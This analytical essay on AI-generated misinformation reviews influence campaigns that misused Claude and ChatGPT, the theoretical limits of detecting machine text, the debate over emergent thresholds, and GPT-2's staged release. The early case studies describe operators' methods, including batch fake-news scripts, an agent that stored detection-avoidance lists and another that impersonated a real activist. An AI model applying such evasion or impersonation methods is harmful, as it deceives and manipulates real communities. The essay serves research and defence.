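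If this is right, the limited demand for misinformation offers little protection. Members of a gardening group don't have to seek out propaganda to notice that everyone in the group suddenly seems to oppose a new law. However, the argument relies much more on what models can do than on observed campaigns. Experiments in which people failed to identify AI teammates or accounts support the claim that personas could blend in, but they don't show that a coordinated group of personas can change what a real community believes.

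Recent campaigns have automated some of their work. Anthropic (2026) banned a user who ran about 300 fake influencer accounts against the Muslim Brotherhood, and linked that user to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The user kept a file of instructions that gave the model, Claude, the same mission in hundreds of sessions. In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts and a script that requested fake news in batches of 15 headlines and three full stories. The script's output became videos that a second program scheduled for YouTube. A Kenyan operator asked for exactly 50 tweets at a time and told the model to make them look spontaneous.

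The case closest to a swarm involved people linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group. They shared an AI agent that kept long-term memory files, including lists of banned words and ways to avoid detection. The agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to copy the activist's style, then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an impersonator. Posing as someone the contacts already trusted also solved the problem of reaching an audience, at least for those few people. But people still directed the work, and a committee approved content.

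On the Breakout Scale, Anthropic rated the Kenyan operation Category 1, the activist's impersonators Category 2, and the Bangladeshi and Emirati operations Category 3. It found no evidence that the Bangladeshi videos reached beyond the channels that carried them, and it couldn't confirm broad public attention for the Emirati network. These ratings are evidence against the idea that automated personas already have a large effect, but they are a poor test of the swarm argument because the scale is based on whether stories spread to the press and prominent people. A network that quietly shifted opinion in 500 small groups could succeed and still get a low rating. Testing for that would require measuring members' beliefs before and after, and none of these reports includes such measurements. DiResta, a researcher of online manipulation, also treats the effect on public opinion as an open question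 in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), though she accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns.

### What the record misses

Companies can report only the campaigns they catch, and skilled operators are harder to catch. Suppose 80 of 100 campaigns are clumsy and 20 are skilled, and companies catch half of the clumsy ones but a tenth of the skilled ones. The record will contain 40 clumsy campaigns and two skilled ones. A reader would conclude that about 5% of campaigns are skilled, when the true figure is 20%.

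The bias can also run the other way, because a false story that reaches millions of people attracts fact-checkers. But they often can't tell who started it. In March 2026 the fact-checking outlet Lupa Media examined a false TikTok video about Ecuadorians recruited to fight for Ukraine, but OpenAI didn't publicly connect such stories to the Russian operation until October. OpenAI could make the connection because the operators had described their work to ChatGPT when using it to write reports to their superiors. Linvill told NPR that using AI as a shortcut helped get them caught. If they had written those reports themselves, OpenAI's record might not include its most successful campaign.

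Bot Mutiny gives a total of 30 campaigns for OpenAI over two and a half years, which is also too few to reveal a trend in success. If each campaign had the same one-in-30 chance of reaching Category 5, we would expect one such case, and it could have occurred in any year. The single case in October 2026 therefore doesn't show that campaigns became more effective as models improved.

Each company also sees only part of a campaign. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned after its exposure in 2024 and used other companies' tools to make videos. Social media platforms can't see the prompts behind the posts. In a comment to reporters that the radio station WDBO published, Anthropic said it may see an operation "while the operation is still being built", but it often can't tell how many people the finished posts reach. The companies also choose which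 cases to publish, and those that sell language models have reasons both to advertise their vigilance and to find that misuse had little effect.

Fewer people outside the companies can now fill the gaps. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that exchanged information about foreign campaigns with private companies. When operators use open-weight models, investigators depend largely on slips such as DC Weekly's leaked notes, which become rarer as models get better at producing only the requested text.

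## Whether risk rises smoothly or crosses thresholds

Thirty known campaigns are too few to show whether operators benefited gradually or suddenly as models improved. Experiments that run the same test on a series of models can show whether a change is gradual or sudden, but only for the one thing they measure. OpenAI's 2020 news quiz is still the most useful of these experiments because it tested eight models that differed mainly in size.

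### The detection curve

Readers' answers were correct 76% of the time for the quiz's smallest model, which has 125 million parameters, and 52% of the time for GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Accuracy therefore fell 24 points over a 1,400-fold increase in size, or 7.6 points per tenfold increase. A straight line fitted to all eight scores falls slightly less steeply, at 6.5 points per tenfold increase. The table gives the same calculations for sensitivity (d′), also per tenfold increase in size.

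| Parameters | d′ from the quiz | d′ on the best straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 1.41 | 1.08 |
| 350 million | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 760 million | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 13 billion | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 175 billion | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The line falls by 0.35 per tenfold increase in parameters. Every model with at least 760 million parameters is within 0.13 of it. Only the two smallest models are far from it, and the gap between them is the only place there might be a step. But measured sensitivity is higher again at 760 million parameters, which shouldn't happen if readers had really lost most of their sensitivity at 350 million. Each d′ also has a margin of error of about 0.2, not counting the variation due to which 25 headlines OpenAI picked.

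So the decline looks smooth, but its slope is uncertain. Without the smallest model, the line falls by only 0.25 per tenfold increase in model size, and it reaches zero at about 430 billion parameters instead of about 150 billion.

OpenAI fitted a different curve to the scores, a power law in which accuracy is multiplied by about 0.9 for each tenfold increase in model size. If the curve continued, readers would be right only 46% of the time when judging text from a model ten times larger than GPT-3. Scores below 50% are possible, and one occurred in the Turing test when GPT-4.5 played a slang-using character. But they require text that seems more human than what people write, and closer imitation alone wouldn't produce it, because even a perfect imitation would leave readers at 50%.

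That floor limits what the quiz can show about risk. After 2020, models became cheaper, more knowledgeable and much better at following instructions, but none of this could have lowered a score that was already close to chance.

### How smooth gains turn into jumps

One measure can jump even when the model improves steadily. Suppose each sentence a model writes is sound with probability p, independently of the others. A 20-sentence article is then flawless with probability p²⁰.

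| Chance that a sentence is sound | Average flawed sentences per article | Flawless articles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

An editor who corrects every article would have steadily less work, but an operator who publishes articles unread and can't tolerate any flaws would see the model go from useless to mostly usable between the second row and the last.

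Researchers have argued over the same effect in tests of language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. For example, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, but the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. In another test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and OpenAI suspected a flaw in the model's design. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a major design change.

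Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed most such jumps to the scoring. If an answer counts only when all of its L tokens are right, then

accuracy ≈ p^L, with p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

Here p is the chance of getting one token right, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants. Because α is negative, p rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Raising p to the power L produces the apparent jump, as in the 20-sentence example. The formula treats errors as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false, but its curves resembled the published ones.

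They tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many tokens were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, scores improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more problems, the small models did slightly better than chance, which earlier tests had been too short to show. They could also create jumps by changing the scoring. The error of some image-copying networks fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of images copied with an error below a chosen cut-off rose sharply.

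More than 92% of the emergent abilities identified on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. Those measures are also among the most common ways to score a test, which makes the figure less striking.

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that strict scoring is often appropriate, since someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for 37. He also pointed to tasks where scores jump even with partial credit, such as writing words in the phonetic alphabet, and said he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict when a strict score would rise. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists three more tasks where scores jump even with partial credit, including French-to-English translation.

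Both sides accept that steady improvement can produce a sudden change in a strict score. For misinformation, the question is then how strictly people judge the text. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study of whether human judgment has thresholds. The news quiz suggests that readers' ability to spot machine-written text declines gradually, and the GPT-2 surveys suggest that readers are lenient, since many noticed errors in the ship stories and believed the stories anyway. An investigator looking for one post that gives an account away is much stricter.

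### Thresholds that survive a change of measure

Some later experiments found sudden changes that don't depend on how the tests are scored. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mix of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. They compared the models by training loss (the logarithm of perplexity) rather than size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, even when one was many times larger.

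On four tests, two of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, every model scored close to chance until its loss fell to about 2.2 (a perplexity of about 9). The scores then climbed gradually. For the exam questions, the same pattern appeared in the probability that models gave to the right answer, so strict marking didn't cause it. The other eight tests, which included reading comprehension and choosing a plausible continuation of a passage, improved from the beginning.

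Writing a passable news story seems closer to continuing a passage than to solving a math problem, so these results suggest that a gradual rise in fluency is more likely than a sudden one. A lie that has to fit specialist knowledge might be different, because a model might be unable to produce one until it had learned the subject. Du and colleagues didn't test either kind of writing. Their threshold of 2.2 also applies only to their mixture of text and their tokenizer, so it can't be used for another family of models.

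Luck in training can also create the appearance of a threshold. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points and tested them on adding numbers longer than any they had trained on. At many sizes, some models learned the task fairly well and others failed almost completely, with few in between. As size increased, the share that succeeded rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could see either a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on luck.

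The same thing happened when the researchers reset the last layer of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and retrained it 80 times on news mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies never learned to give an answer in the right form and scored near zero, while the others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All the copies of a model three times larger reached that level. The two clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure. OpenAI's quiz tested only one trained model per size, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the unevenness in its results, such as the rebound at 760 million parameters.

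The dispute isn't settled. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuous behaviour on continuous measures too, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the suddenness of emergent abilities contested.

For people trying to anticipate misuse, the best results across many developers matter more than any single model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. For each of six tests, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of training computation. Plotted against computation on a logarithmic scale, these near-best scores were flat at first, then rose steeply, then flattened again. On four of the tests, curves fitted to older models predicted newer models'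 near-best scores with an error of less than two percentage points. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve at the same amount of computation.

An S-curve rises smoothly, but a developer who goes from a model near the bottom of the steep part to one near the top will see what looks like a jump. The mathematics scores also show that better training methods can move a model past a threshold without extra computation.

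### A limit on any detector

Software can find differences between human and machine text that readers miss, so a threshold for readers needn't be a threshold for detectors. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to every possible detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, also called AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much two sources of text differ. It is the largest difference, across all sets of texts, between the chance that a machine's text belongs to the set and the chance that a person's does. If 30% of machine posts and 10% of human posts contain a word from some list, TV is at least 0.2. TV is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when they have no texts in common.

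By this definition, a detector that wrongly flags a share x of human texts can catch at most a share x + TV of machine texts, or all of them if x + TV exceeds 1. Averaging that maximum over every x from 0 to 1 gives the formula.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.50 |

The limit on detector performance has no threshold, but it falls faster as TV approaches zero. Reducing TV from 1.0 to 0.8 lowers the limit by 0.02, while reducing it from 0.2 to 0 lowers it by 0.18. A model can therefore become much more like a human writer with little effect on good detectors, and a later improvement of similar size can make them much less accurate.

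Nobody can measure total variation distance (TV) directly for real text, because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with the name of its group, and compared the resulting sequences with those from human web pages. The estimated distance shrank with each increase in size across the four GPT-2 models. Sorting tokens into groups hides differences, so the true distances could be much larger than estimated. The trend supports the idea that detection gets harder as models grow, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 was near the point where detection fails.

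Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that an investigator rarely has just one text. A social media account may have hundreds of posts, and small differences add up. If δ is the TV for one text, the number of texts needed to reach an AUROC of ε grows in proportion to

(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

Unless human and machine text are exactly alike, enough texts will always reveal the source. Halving δ, the difference between the two, quadruples the number of texts required. Suppose an investigator needs 100 posts when δ is 0.1, and therefore 400 when it is 0.05. If an operator abandons each account after 200 posts, the investigator can detect the accounts in the first case but not in the second, so the limit on posts per account creates a threshold even though the model's writing changed only slightly.

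The basic version of this proof assumes that all the texts are independent and come from the same source. The best possible detector also has to know exactly how likely each of the two sources is to produce each text. Real accounts often mix copied, human and generated posts, and an investigator doesn't know which model or instructions the operator used. Chakraborty and colleagues extended the result to texts that depend on one another. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes the reply as correcting an overly pessimistic conclusion. That seems fair for long-lived accounts but less so for disposable ones.

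### Pooling many readers

A crowd might be good at detecting machine-generated text even if each reader is only slightly better than chance. If 100 readers are each right 55% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. At 52%, readers' accuracy on GPT-3's text, the majority would be right about 66% of the time with 100 readers and about 90% with 1,000. Large groups would then have a reliable way to detect text fluent enough to fool individual readers.

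But readers make the same mistakes. Of those who gave an answer about GPT-3's article on the Methodist split, only 12% were right. A majority vote of a hundred such readers would almost certainly be wrong, and adding more readers would make the wrong answer look more certain.

If 80% of readers are right about half the articles in a set and 30% are right about the other half, the average is 55%, as before. The majority is right about the first half and wrong about the second, so it scores 50% however many people vote. Pooling votes corrects individual lapses of attention but not shared false beliefs, such as the belief that a machine would make spelling mistakes. Pooling worked so well for the five heavy chatbot users in Russell and colleagues' study because each had learned signs that do distinguish machine-generated text from human writing.

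### The weakest step

Detection is one of several steps between a model and any harm. Loth and colleagues borrow the term "kill chain" from cybersecurity, where it means the stages an attack has to complete. Their version has five stages: studying the targets, creating the content, delivering it, influencing beliefs, and avoiding being traced. A defender needs to interrupt only one. Loth and colleagues warn that the stages of a real campaign overlap and repeat, so they use the chain to sort possible defences and don't claim it predicts what a campaign will do.

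A simple version of the chain can still show where thresholds come from. Let W be the number of posts a campaign can write in a week, C the number it can check, and D the number its accounts can put in front of readers. Its output is

R = min(W, C, D)

Suppose a campaign can write 500 posts (W), check 3,000 (C) and place 2,000 through its accounts (D), so it puts out 500. A model that doubles its writing capacity doubles its output, and one that quadruples it raises output to 2,000, but further increases in writing capacity add nothing. If the campaign's accounts could place only 500 posts, the model would not raise output. If the model becomes reliable enough that checking is no longer worthwhile, C drops out of the formula, and a campaign that was short of checkers expands at once to as many posts as its accounts can place.

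When each step either succeeds or fails for a given reader, the success rates multiply. If 90% of posts are usable, 5% of users read a given post and 10% of those believe it, 0.45% of users end up believing a usable post. Making every post usable raises this to 0.5%, while doubling the readership raises it to 0.9%. In 2019, when far fewer outputs were usable, better text would have made a much larger difference. Persuasion similarly levelled off once nearly every message was coherent and argued the intended side.

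Fluency stops being the weakest step at different points for different kinds of text, partly because they differ in length. The table shows the p²⁰ calculation applied to a review of 5 sentences, an article of 20, and a conversation in which the model writes 100.

| Chance that a sentence is sound | Flawless reviews | Flawless articles | Flawless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
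| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A model must write 87% of its sentences without flaws for half of its reviews to be flawless. The figure rises to 97% for articles and 99.3% for conversations. These numbers exaggerate the differences because flaws tend to cluster, readers forgive many of them, and a chatbot can explain away an odd remark when asked.

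The order matches what happened. In 2017, readers failed to detect five in six restaurant reviews written by a recurrent network. News articles became similarly hard to detect with GPT-3 in 2020. In five-minute conversations in 2025, judges could still usually identify GPT-4.5 unless it was told to play a character. The tests differed too much to date the three thresholds exactly, but they make it unlikely that a single model crossed them all.

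Once the text is good enough, some other step limits the risk. A restaurant's page already has readers, so a fake review mainly has to get past the site's filter. An article needs an outlet to publish it, and better English can help with that, as the Iranian operators found when they pitched to editors. A conversation needs a stranger willing to spend several minutes on it, which fluency doesn't guarantee. The question of when generated text became dangerous therefore has at least three answers, and for conversations the answer depends more on who can attract users than on how well the model writes.

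Sharp thresholds for individual operators can also add up to a smooth rise overall. In Musser's cost model, a language model starts to save money once somewhere between about 12% and 51% of its drafts are usable, depending on wages and how fast people work. As models improved across that range, operators would have adopted them at different times, so the total amount of generated propaganda might have grown over years even if each operator switched in a week.

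### Loth's indistinguishability threshold

Loth (2026) makes the most explicit recent claim of a threshold in his dissertation, *The Indistinguishability Threshold*, arguing that people can already no longer tell generated content from human work. The dissertation uses the same survey platform as his team's studies of news fragments. He reports that detection of AI-written news has fallen to about 50%, regardless of readers' age or digital literacy, and concludes that protection should come from records of where content originated and from preparing people in advance.

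The survey data can't show where such a threshold lies. Finding one requires models on both sides of it, but the ratings for all six models in *Can Humans Tell?* fell between 0.44 and 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is the midpoint. Adding a few models whose text readers can easily identify as machine-generated, such as the smallest GPT-2, would have shown whether detection drops suddenly or gradually.

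The evidence that readers are now past the threshold is also weak, because Loth and colleagues had too few human-written texts to rule out a difference as large as those found in other 2026 studies. Some results in the kill-chain paper also fit poorly with a threshold that every model has crossed. On a scale where lower means more human, GPT-3.5's texts averaged 0.463 (95% interval 0.430 to 0.495), while texts by Gemma, a small open model, averaged 0.545 (0.517 to 0.572). Human text has only one average, so at least one of these models must differ from it. GPT-4o, the most advanced model tested, averaged 0.498, so its texts seemed no more human than GPT-3.5's. The finding about digital literacy is doubtful too, because the team's two papers report conflicting results on whether people familiar with fake news are more accurate.

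Any such threshold also depends on the chosen cut-off. On the straight line through OpenAI's quiz results, d′ falls below 0.5 at about 6 billion parameters and below 0.1 at about 80 billion. Either could count as the point where readers can no longer tell the difference, and a larger study could move that point by detecting a smaller difference. The threshold also changes if readers use chatbots every day or see a hundred posts from an account instead of one. Researchers therefore have to specify the readers, the length of text and the margin of error before they can test whether text is indistinguishable.

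One of Loth's findings concerns a different risk, the "liar's dividend", in which people dismiss authentic content as AI-generated. A politician can dismiss a real leaked letter this way without using AI at all. This risk depends on how fluent people believe machines are, so it could keep growing after detection scores stop falling.

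## Staged release and the thresholds that followed it

In 2019, with almost none of this evidence available, OpenAI had to decide how fluent a model it could safely publish. It published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, an approach it called staged release.

### Four sizes in nine months

| 2019 | Parameters | Growth from the previous model | What OpenAI cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | Fear that people would misuse the larger models |
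| May | 355 million | 2.9 times | Many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | 2.2 times | Partners' research, talks with groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 2.0 times | A small gain in credibility, no strong evidence of misuse |

In February, OpenAI withheld the larger models, the training code and the data. It expected other researchers to reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May, OpenAI explained that the intervals between releases would give people time to study each model, debate its effects on society and look for harm before the next one appeared. It said it had weighed several factors in releasing the 355-million-parameter model, including how easily different users could get coherent text from it, how much human work this took, and how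 soon someone else would publish an equivalent.

OpenAI gave the larger models to research partners before releasing them to the public. Cornell ran the credibility surveys, and the University of Oregon tested GPT-2 for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked after the model had been fine-tuned on a particular subject. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that it could then generate propaganda for each ideology. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's full account of the process, recommends this combination of staged release and partnerships.

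By August, there was evidence both for and against further release. In the post releasing the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI wrote that Cornell's survey and the Grover results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". It had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a full-size copy. OpenAI said that misuse of the new model or a partner's findings could still change its plan to publish the largest one, but it didn't say what finding would be enough.

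OpenAI released the full model in November, as the last stage. It said that Cornell's credibility scores made it "more inclined to release" the model, because the score seemed only slightly higher than the 774-million-parameter version's, by 0.19 points out of 10. Other developers had published larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its timetable to give the field a complete example of a staged release to learn from.

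### Comparing each model with the last

The survey was too small to measure that gain precisely. The true figure could have been as high as 0.6 points, nearly as large as the earlier 0.65-point gain. By OpenAI's reasoning, the earlier gain should have counted against releasing the 774-million-parameter model, but Cornell didn't measure it until October, two months after the release.

When risk rises smoothly, each model looks only slightly riskier than the one before. Suppose OpenAI had been willing to accept a gain of up to 0.7 points. Each of the two larger models would have passed when compared with its predecessor, but the largest would have failed when compared with the 355-million-parameter model, because the two gains add up to 0.84.

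The effect is much stronger over a longer series. In a straight-line fit to OpenAI's 2020 quiz results, readers' sensitivity (d′) falls by about 0.1 each time model size doubles. A developer who accepted a drop of up to 0.2 from one model to the next would approve every doubling. After ten doublings, model size would have grown from 125 million parameters to 128 billion, and d′ would have fallen from about 1.1 to almost zero. Requiring a statistically significant difference wouldn't help, because the quiz had a margin of error of about 0.2 for each model and would have missed most of these drops. A developer could also pass the test more easily by increasing model size in smaller steps or surveying fewer people.

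OpenAI never said it was following such a rule, and the credibility scores were only one of its reasons. There is also a good argument for comparing neighbouring models. Nobody can recall a published model, so the only question left in November was what the full model would add to what people could already download. That is the right question for a single release, but OpenAI controlled the whole series, and a developer who asks only that question each time never decides whether the series should go ahead.

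OpenAI could have avoided this by comparing every model with a fixed baseline, the real *Times* article, which 83% of readers found credible. In Cornell's surveys, the hand-picked stories from the smallest model, with 355 million parameters, reached 80% of that figure, and those from the two larger models reached 90%. A limit of 85% of the baseline, set in February, would have allowed the smallest model and stopped the other two. The 85% figure is arbitrary, and a credible story isn't necessarily harmful. Still, a developer that sets a limit in advance has to defend it before knowing which models it will stop.

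Comparing neighbouring models works better if risk jumps, because the jump will show up as one large difference. The developer still has to measure the quantity that jumps. In the earlier example of an operator deciding whether to check posts, cutting the failure rate from 2% to 1% made it cheaper to publish everything unread. Readers who each rated one story would hardly have noticed that improvement.

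Staged release is also justified, even if every step is small, because delay gives people time to adapt. Researchers used the time well. OpenAI published about 250,000 sample texts for each model and sampling method in May, and had trained its RoBERTa detector by November. The public adapted much less, and in 2021 crowd workers still expected machines to make grammatical mistakes. Most people learned what generated text looks like years later by using chatbots, and a delay of a few months could not have replaced that experience.

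### The charge of hype

The Next Web reported that OpenAI briefed selected journalists under an embargo, so a wave of alarming articles appeared on the day of the announcement. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton responded in an essay on Zeus News that GPT-2 was good but ordinary work that dozens of other laboratories might have produced within a month or two. Another researcher, Anima Anandkumar, accused OpenAI of using the supposed danger as clickbait.

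Lipton thought both sides had a point. He had considered fabricated text a real risk since 2015, when he trained recurrent networks to imitate the style of particular product reviewers. But he didn't see what OpenAI would achieve by withholding a model that others could build. A reader replied that OpenAI had already said it expected others to replicate the model and wanted only to gain some time. Lipton responded that OpenAI's answer was unconvincing and that a publicity stunt was a poor way to start a serious discussion.

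Lipton was largely right about how quickly others could build such a model. The Grover team revealed one of the same size in May. Publishing one took longer, partly because other developers also held back. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and the Grover team adopted staged approaches like OpenAI's. Even if OpenAI wanted publicity, its example probably delayed the spread of large models by some months.

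### Awareness or secrecy

Hugh Zhang argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that OpenAI should release its model. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Public awareness protects people only from the deceptive kind, because those who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool. Stalin's censors could erase his enemies from pictures because few people knew it was possible, while Photoshop did little damage because everyone knew about it. Zhang concluded that the best protection against generated text was to make its power widely known. He also argued that researchers need published models to check one another's claims and build on one another's work.

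Zhang doubted that GPT-2 was dangerous. In the GPT-2 story about unicorns that OpenAI showcased, the animals have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. He accepted a short delay in releasing some deceptive technologies, provided that the developer committed to a release date.

Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He worried less about long articles than about astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. Repeated wording had exposed the fake comments on net neutrality, and GPT-2 could vary the wording at almost no cost. He also rejected the comparison with Photoshop. A picture usually supports a written or spoken claim, so people who stop trusting pictures can still rely on words, but people who stop trusting words have no obvious substitute. The remedies he could think of, such as verifying every user's identity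 or trusting only people one knows, would make the internet worse.

Later evidence supports parts of both arguments. Awareness protected readers less than Zhang expected, because knowing that machines can write well doesn't help a reader identify which posts are machine-written. Crowd workers barely improved at telling the difference after a few minutes of training, and general suspicion makes it easier to dismiss genuine documents. Zelikman expected that publishing a model would flood discussion sites with realistic fake posts, but the campaigns on record have mostly had trouble finding readers.

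The two essays were closer on delay than their titles suggest. Zelikman said he would probably have supported a fixed delay of some months if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem in that time. He also admitted that the governments and large companies with the most to gain from GPT-2 were best able to build their own.

### Two attempts to copy GPT-2

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had never worked with transformers before he tried to replicate the full GPT-2 model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) he estimated that it had taken him about 200 hours and €600 to €800, plus a large amount of free computing from Google. He announced that he would publish the model on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

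Leahy's copy was much weaker than GPT-2. In an *Addendum*, he gave its perplexity on LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word, as 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. He thought it generated worse text than even the smallest version OpenAI had published. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, so the difference came from training details that OpenAI's paper left out. After talking to OpenAI and others, he decided not to publish his model. By then he had come to think researchers should respect one another's safety concerns, even about a model that might be harmless, so that the habit would exist when someone built a dangerous one.

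Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, succeeded in replicating GPT-2 that August. They adapted Grover's published code and assembled their own version of OpenAI's training data from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. *OpenGPT-2* values the computing, which Google again provided, at about $50,000 and reports perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. They published the model soon after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version, arguing that withholding it served little purpose because so many people could do the same. Their dataset was still in use years later, with close to 500,000 downloads a month according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

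The Brown release cut the effective delay for a model of GPT-2's full size from nine months to about six. It also weakens the case for giving the November credibility scores much weight. By then anyone could download a model about as good as the one OpenAI was considering releasing, so OpenAI's version added very little to what a propagandist could do, however credible readers found its stories.

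Leahy's failure, however, is evidence that withholding a model can slow down amateurs for a while. As a student working alone, he couldn't reproduce GPT-2 even with a published paper and enough computing power, and the Brown students succeeded with the help of code that another team had released. Withholding the model would hardly have slowed a government with $50,000 and a few experienced engineers.

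### Whether defenders need the generator

Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, gave a different reason for releasing the model. In *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019), he argued that the strongest generator was also the best starting point for a detector, and that defenders who lacked it couldn't study realistic attacks. Grover could recognise its own articles with 92% to 97% accuracy, depending on what the forger was assumed to do, and GPT-2's with 96% accuracy without having trained on any of them. Zellers also complained that OpenAI had shown its best model to journalists while giving researchers a much weaker one.

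Zellers also thought that releasing Grover carried little risk. Propaganda has to stay tightly on message, and Grover needed a lot of human labour to do that. Training the largest version cost only $35,000, so he reasoned that a serious adversary would build something better. Even so, he didn't publish that version openly. He shared it with more than 30 research teams after checking each applicant, and called this process slow and far from ideal.

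OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, which can't write articles, is evidence against the strongest form of his argument. A defender can build a good detector from a generator's output without having the generator. But sample texts cover only the settings the developer chose. To find out what happens when a forger fine-tunes the model or changes how it picks words, defenders need to be able to run it themselves.

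Neither approach produced a detector that a platform could rely on alone. OpenAI estimated in August 2019 that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, a detector that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human posts would flag about ten of them instead of 495.

### Interfaces and open weights

In 2020 OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let approved customers send it requests through an interface. A company can cut off access to an interface, so a mistaken release is easier to correct than under staged release, which can delay publication but can't undo it. Zhang's objection about research still applies, since outsiders can't inspect the model or keep an old version to repeat an experiment.

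Other developers soon published similar models' weights, the parameters needed to run them. In 2022 Meta offered OPT, a model of GPT-3's size, to researchers on request, and BigScience, an international research project, published another, BLOOM, for anyone to download. That October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed in an email to the board that the company publish a model of roughly GPT-3's ability that could run on home computers (court records quoted in Willison, 2026). He wanted to do this before a competitor did, arguing that it would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. Companies evidently weigh competition as well as safety when they decide what to publish.

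OpenAI didn't publish such a model at the time. In early 2025 Altman said he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on publishing weights (Willison, 2025). That August, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

Secrecy would have stopped protecting GPT-2 anyway as training costs fell. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) put the cost of training a comparable model at about $20, or 1/2,500 of the value of the computing the Brown students used in 2019. Any level of fluency that a developer withholds becomes cheap for everyone else within a few years, so withholding a model can only delay access to that fluency.

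In 2023, Irene Solaiman, who had worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI, described a scale of release options. It runs from fully closed systems, through staged release, hosted websites, programming interfaces and downloadable models, to fully open systems whose code and data are also public. *Open for Business* (2023) cites her in arguing that developers use the word "open" for very different things, including systems that reveal little about how they work. These differences matter for misinformation because a propagandist needs only the weights, while researchers investigating what a model learned also need the data, which many "open" developers do not release.

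Limited access returned in 2026 for models that are good at attacking computer systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for equipping defenders before these abilities become widely available.

### Persuasion in OpenAI's framework

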